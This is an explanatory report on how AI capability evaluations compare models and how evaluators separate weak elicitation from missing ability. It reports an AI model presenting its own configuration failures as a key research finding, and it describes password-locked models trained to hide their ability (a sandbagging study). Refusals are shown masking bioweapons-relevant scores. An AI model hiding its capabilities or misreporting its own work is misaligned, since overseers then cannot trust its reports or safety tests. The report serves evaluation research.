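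Other evaluators found similar unevenness. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score on its own index in September, though Astra cost about 40% less per task. After new versions of both models came out in November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable led on physics reasoning and factual knowledge, while Astra led on running scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes, and robotics, where it scored 79 to Fable's 75.

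Astra's relative weakness in software also appeared on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Two organizations using different tasks thus found the same weakness in successive versions of the model, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one benchmark.

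### Tasks from Epoch's own work

Most of the benchmarks behind these indexes have easily graded answers. Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

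Epoch's staff graded the models' work against lists of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean two thirds of the work is done.

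The failures often involved judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable had many examples of Epoch's style but still put so much into one chart that it communicated nothing. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

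In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were no longer tied. Astra again averaged 65%, but Fable scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

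Chance could still account for much of a 17-point difference on so few tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over October's 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points, and a 17-point lead would be hard to explain by luck. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9, and the lead would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. One attempt per task also gives no direct measure of how much a model varies between runs. Hand grading adds another source of error, and all the tasks reflect what one organization values.

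Fable's lead is therefore good evidence that models with equal ECI scores can perform differently on work like Epoch's, but weaker evidence of how large the difference is. It doesn't show that Fable is better at office work in general, because Astra did better on GDPx, which also uses tasks meant to represent professional work.

### Explanations other than post-training

Post-training is the most likely cause, because that is when developers choose which kinds of work a model practices. Models' relative strengths also change quickly. OpenAI's models were at the bottom of the agentic component in 2025, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's test of business workflows with 69%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took just over half as long per task. Training more on such work would produce this kind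 of shift.

A model's advantage on one kind of work could also come from better pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's improvement to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, and mentions targeted training for professional environments. These statements don't show how much each contributed. A base model pretrained on more or better code could start with an advantage in software engineering before any post-training on programming tasks.

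The test conditions may also differ. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The order of two close scores can change if the harness suits one model better than the other, or with the amount of reasoning the evaluator pays for.

The index can also create differences. Epoch AI requires only four benchmark results for a model, so two models' equal scores may come from largely different tests. Some results come from developers, who may publish the flattering ones. Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit this bias. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its index score without improving its work on other tasks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively.

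Comparing a model's scores before and after each stage of training would separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. If the base models behind Astra and Fable had the same strengths, the later differences would have to come from post-training or the test setup. Only the two companies can make that comparison. Both published a measurement of their base models in late 2026, though for a different purpose.

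### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to set shared safety limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on November 30 with a call for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and for safeguards before each step up.

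OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began to solve open mathematics problems at around 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

The measure doesn't depend on a prompt, an answer format or a harness, and developers can calculate it before post-training begins. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures. A METR commenter quoted there prefers it to counting computation, because much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently.

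In a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own figures. But loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared two OpenAI models from 2024 that both had a loss of about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scored 127 and the reasoning model o1 scored 142.5. If that index uses a scale like Epoch's, the difference is more than three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

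Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. For instance, a developer could lower the loss by training on text that resembles the test code, without making the model much more capable. A limit on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. And because each company uses its own code, their figures aren't comparable. A loss of 0.80 on repetitive code might reflect a weaker model than a loss of 0.90 on varied code. A shared test set would make the figures comparable but wouldn't fix the other problems. Kaplan also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

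*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much improvement perplexity misses. Ivanov estimated that when the perplexity of their base models stays the same, the ECI of open reasoning models rises 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. The estimate barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code. If the best open models gained 10 points in a year, a new model with last year's perplexity would gain about 5, from better post-training and more computation at the time of use. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for leading closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and would probably slow it less if companies moved their effort to post-training.

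Perplexity could still help explain the difference between Astra and Fable. If both companies tested their base models on the same unseen code and mathematics, and Fable's had much lower perplexity only on the code, that would suggest Fable's strength in software began in pretraining. Their published figures can't show this because each company used only its own code.

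## How can an evaluator tell weak elicitation from missing ability?

Success at a task shows that a model has the ability, barring luck or leaked answers, but failure can mean either that the ability is missing or that the test didn't bring it out. To find out which, an evaluator changes the test conditions or gives the model a little training, then checks whether the score rises. A rise usually means the first score understated the model's ability. If the score doesn't rise, the evaluator has ruled out only one explanation, so the case for a missing ability strengthens slowly as more remedies fail.

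### Low scores in safety tests

This asymmetry matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe to release. A model that fails to carry out a cyberattack in the developer's test might manage it once a user finds a better prompt. If anyone can download the model, outsiders can also fine-tune it, and the developer can't take it back. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have brought out previously unseen abilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

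Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But it declined to answer many questions fully, and counting those as correct raises the score to 90%. These percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions from its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Counting refusals as correct assumes that Astra would have answered all of those questions correctly, while excluding them assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. Both methods put the score above the warning level.

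For some tests of more advanced biology, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which is not trained to refuse. In predicting how mutations change a protein's function, this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, both well below the warning level of 0.60. Refusals therefore don't explain the low score. But the result doesn't show how well Astra could do after training on the task.

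How much elicitation effort is enough depends on who might misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to estimate what people with different skills, expertise and computing power could get from a model. A lone user with a chat window can try many prompts but probably can't build a team of cooperating agents. The institute cites research in which elicitation gave the same improvement in performance as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training.

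### Prompts, attempts and harnesses

The easiest check is to read the failed attempts. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on a task that required output in a structured data format. Each model got the same prompt twice, first with a limit of 1,500 output tokens and then with 8,000. Eight models hit the lower limit before finishing and returned invalid output, but all 11 returned valid output under the higher limit. Someone who saw only the first results might have concluded that most of these models couldn't use the format.

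The next step is to write a better prompt or add worked examples. A jump in the score shows that the model had the ability, unless the prompt supplied it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a test of translating single French words. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the answers. If the new prompts don't help, the evaluator has learned little, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

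More attempts can reveal an ability that a model shows only occasionally. Even a few successes show that the model can do the task, though unreliably, if guessing can't explain them. If all n attempts fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. After 100 failures, this upper bound is about 3%. It applies only to the prompt, tools and limits used in those attempts.

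Longer attempts help on some tests much more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised token limits far above the usual on most benchmarks and let the models submit many answers to each task. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together.

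| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from raised limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
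| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because they come from only 12 problems. The gains from repeated submissions are also larger than a user would see, since a model got credit if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Much of the larger gain reflects the model's ability to find the answer when reliable feedback shows that it should keep looking. A user who can't check the answers won't get that benefit.

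When a model's score stops rising with more tokens, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may have little of the task left to complete. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving before they reached the token limit. Sonnet seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On a separate set of 71 security tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores certainly understate their ability. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A fixed token limit can therefore hide more and more of the progress between generations.

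The evaluator can next try a different harness. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort rose 36 points when the harness changed, as described earlier, which shows that the first harness was limiting its score. Such a rise is good evidence of weak elicitation only if the new harness contains no knowledge of the test. If the score stays the same across several very different harnesses, the harness is less likely to be the cause, although they may all share a flaw such as a tight time limit.

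### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Light fine-tuning takes more resources than these steps and requires access that many companies don't give outsiders. But it can close gaps that no known prompt closes, and train-before-test applies it to every model in a comparison. Greenblatt and colleagues checked how reliable fine-tuning is by using models whose best score they knew. They trained open models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password was the best score. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password and measured how much of the difference between the scores with and without it they recovered.

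Fine-tuning on good examples usually recovered nearly all of the difference. On tasks with long answers, such as writing short programs and solving MATH problems, a single example often recovered most of it. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of the correct answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B but remained below their ceilings, however many examples they received. On a task that required explaining mistakes in code, even good examples left the models far below their ceilings, probably because the models couldn't imitate them closely. Greenblatt and colleagues note that these results weaken the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 safety tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude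 model for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning doesn't raise a score, the reason may be the examples rather than missing ability.

Reinforcement learning takes the most compute of these tests, but it needs no example answers, only a way to check the model's own. In the same study, it recovered most of the difference on programming and on explaining mistakes. It did worse on MATH, where the models started by imitating a model with 1 billion parameters that was almost never right. When the starting answers were random tokens, the models learned nothing. GRPO has the same problem with a task the model never solves. If reinforcement learning fails to raise a score, an evaluator should check how many attempts earned a reward, because a run with no rewards is almost no evidence that the ability is missing. Fine-tuning on mediocre examples first often helped the models reach high scores sooner. Test-time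 RL alignment similarly begins with a single question whose answer is known.

Ordinary elicitation gaps may be harder to close than these results suggest. The researchers had trained the models to do the tasks well with the password, so the ability was probably easier to elicit than one that nobody has trained a model to use. In a toy experiment, models trained with the password from the start needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned it in later fine-tuning.

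### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A jump in score after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is harder to interpret than one after a prompt change, because the training may have taught the model something new. In the password experiments, the researchers knew the model already had the ability, but an evaluator who doesn't know this has to judge from how the score rose.

One clue is how many examples the model needs to improve. The answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits of information, so 50 answers carry at most 100 bits, about as much as 12 characters of plain text. The questions contain some facts too, but if 50 examples raise a model's score from 25% to 70% on a thousand questions about unrelated facts, the model must have known most of those facts already. The argument is weaker for tasks that depend on one simple rule, because a single worked example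 could teach the rule.

Needing many training examples to raise a score doesn't prove that the model learned something new. In the password experiments, eliciting the model's ability on MMLU took hundreds of examples, even though the ability was already there. Small gains can also come from training that contains nothing useful. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their models on more answers from the weak model those models already imitated, scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. An evaluator can therefore use training on deliberately poor examples as a baseline for judging small gains.

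A second clue is whether the model also improves on task types left out of the training. Suppose an evaluator trains a model only on algebra and its geometry score rises just as much. The algebra examples can't have taught it facts about geometry, so the training probably brought out something the model could already do, or taught a general habit such as checking each step. In the password experiments, training on one area of mathematics fully recovered performance in the others, while results on MMLU varied by subject. If only the trained type improves, the model may have learned it from the examples, or each type may have its own elicitation gap. The knights and knaves training described earlier, which barely helped with other logic puzzles, fits either explanation.

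An evaluator can usually learn more from the learning curve, which shows the score after different amounts of training, than from the final score. In this invented example, two models have almost the same score as each other at the start of training and again at the end.

| Training examples | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 58 | 31 |
| 100 | 65 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 51 |
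| 10,000 | 68 | 67 |

Model A made almost all of its gain within 100 examples, which suggests it only needed to learn what kind of answer the test required. Model B improved steadily and gained 30 points after the first 100 examples, so it was probably learning the task. Many real curves combine the two patterns, as in the GSM8K experiment described earlier, where reasoning errors kept falling long after formatting errors had levelled off. Poor examples or a badly chosen learning rate can make model A's curve look like model B's, so a slow rise is weaker evidence of missing ability than a fast rise is of weak elicitation.

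An older study shows how gradual the change from revealing to teaching can be. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used partly trained copies of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. As in the experiments on emergence described earlier, more fine-tuning examples let weaker and weaker models rise above the lowest scores on MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers described this with two equations:

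score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, where lower is better, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the score of a model that can't do the task, and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. A, k, α and C come from fitting the curve to the results. Snell and colleagues calculated E for the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict how low a model's loss would have to be for it to succeed without fine-tuning. Their best estimates on four benchmarks were within 0.1 of the true loss, and in some cases they worked from models trained with a quarter of the computation needed.

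Success after fine-tuning therefore predicted what stronger models would do with a prompt. It doesn't mean the weak models could already do the task, because the point at which scores began to rise depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. But data alone wasn't enough, since the weakest models stayed at the bottom even after fine-tuning, so an evaluator can also give the same training to a much weaker model as a check. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the task.

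How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose of the test. If fine-tuning on 500 examples makes a model dangerous, anyone with similar examples and the means to fine-tune it can do the same, whether the ability was already there or came from the training. The distinction is essential to claims about what the model could do before the training.

### Separate tasks for tuning and testing

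An evaluator who keeps fixing failures can end up fitting the prompts and software to particular test questions. METR's 2024 guidelines guard against this by using two sets of tasks. The evaluator improves the setup on a development suite and measures the final score on a separate test suite. How to treat a failure depends on its cause:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would help on almost any task. The software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. The evaluator fixes these failures even on the test suite, or counts the attempt as a success.
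- A real failure has no obvious fix, for example when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to fix these on the development suite, but any that remain on the test suite count as failures.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for one task that could cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause careless mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can either fix these failures during the test or try to solve them on the development suite and accept the rest.

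METR suggests treating a failure as spurious, meaning that it comes from weak elicitation rather than missing ability, if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and if it keeps happening in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how many tokens it can use, the failure is spurious, but if it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others, it has a real weakness in judging its own resources.

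The guidelines also list warning signs. A much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite suggests that the setup fits the development tasks too closely. Low scores on even the easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. At the end, evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to do so. A serious but unsuccessful attempt by a second team is probably the best evidence that a low score reflects missing ability.

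Patching failures and counting them as successes raises scores. That suits safety testing, where underestimating a model is usually the worse mistake. But in a comparison between models, a model whose failures get more attention will gain an unfair advantage.

METR still works this way. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a limit that better elicitation won't remove.

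OpenAI says it tried different prompts and harnesses on Astra where relevant, and it calls its safety test results a lower bound. Almost any test result is a lower bound, so to judge how much better the model might do, readers also need to know what the evaluators tried. Under the AI Security Institute's protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot study and record which methods helped and which didn't. The negative results matter because they are the evidence for any claim that an ability is missing.

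### New and sealed tasks

Newly written tasks guard against the opposite mistake, a score that overstates ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Contamination may not explain the whole 61-point difference, because the newer flaws could be harder to exploit. The scoring may also differ, since the original test gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the new results in terms of complete exploits.

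Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, describe two similar experiments with older models. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, and found that some models' accuracy was as much as 13% lower on it than on GSM8K. Another team removed faulty questions from GSM8K and found that they had hidden a real difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B. The two models had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

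Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam. Developers would submit their models before anyone outside the organizing committee knew the questions or the types of task. The organizers would run every model in the same harness and publish the questions, software and results. Developers couldn't tune their models to the questions or test many versions and report the best one. On one public leaderboard, companies privately tested up to 27 versions of a model before choosing which to release.

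A sealed exam doesn't remove elicitation gaps. A single harness can hold a model far below its best performance, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, although Cruz and Aji argue that score differences under a single harness reflect differences between models. Their sample rules allow 30 seconds and 1,000 characters of output per question, which would penalize models that need to reason at length. Models are also more likely to fail because of the format when the task type is unfamiliar. Publishing the questions afterwards lets evaluators investigate by retesting the same models with worked examples or a different format.

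### Searching for weak concepts

Evaluators first have to notice a weakness, and an average score can hide it. In one study, a model that scored 54% overall on MATH scored from 27% to 74% depending on the topic. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to find weak areas much narrower than a topic. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another language model then labels each feature with the concept it seems to represent, such as "Historical date and time period formatting".

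The score for a concept is an average over the benchmark questions, weighted by how active the concept is in each:

concept score = (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here m is the model's score on a question and s is the concept's activity. Suppose a model answers two of three questions correctly. The concept for dates has an activity of 0.1 on each correctly answered question and 0.8 on the other. The model's score for dates is 0.2/1.0, or 20%, although its overall score is 67%.

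Across ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored well on concepts related to programming and badly on ones related to dates, palindromes and politely declining a request. Leaving out a random fifth of the questions barely changed the results. Some of the concept labels can be misleading. For example, few of the benchmarks test whether a model can decline a request, so a low score on that concept shows only that the model did badly on questions in which the concept was active, not that it is bad at declining.

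The search finds concepts on which the model scores badly, but it can't show whether the cause is weak elicitation or missing ability. Bohacek and colleagues point out that a concept can score badly just because it appears in hard questions. The method also relies on the model's internal concepts, so it misses anything the model doesn't represent. Evaluators can write new questions of ordinary difficulty about the weak concepts, then try better prompts, more attempts and light training.

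### What a fair comparison should report

To compare models fairly, an evaluator should report how much effort went into each one, including the hours spent on prompts and software, any training, and the methods that didn't help. The evaluator should also report the harness and its version, the number of attempts, the token and time limits, any feedback the model received, and the method for choosing among several answers.

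McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. This shows whether two models change rank as they get more tokens, and whether either was still improving when the test ended. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation before it runs and reporting it afterwards. Fixing the amount of effort in advance would make it harder to keep improving one model's setup until that model wins.

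The report should also include scores on at least one unfamiliar variant that requires the same skill in a different form. In this invented example, the evaluator spent 20 hours on prompts and harnesses for each model, gave both models five attempts per task and the same token limits, and averaged the scores over those attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared harness | 61 | 58 |
| Best harness found for each model | 66 | 70 |
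| New variant, best harness | 48 | 63 |
| New variant with five worked examples | 63 | 65 |

Model A leads by 3 points in the shared harness and trails by 4 when each model uses its own best harness. On the new variant, it trails by 15. Adding five worked examples that explain the format without revealing any answers cuts the gap to 2 points, so most of A's extra loss came from the unfamiliar format. If the examples had not helped, the next step would be light fine-tuning on a few dozen tasks in the new format, with a separate set held back for testing.
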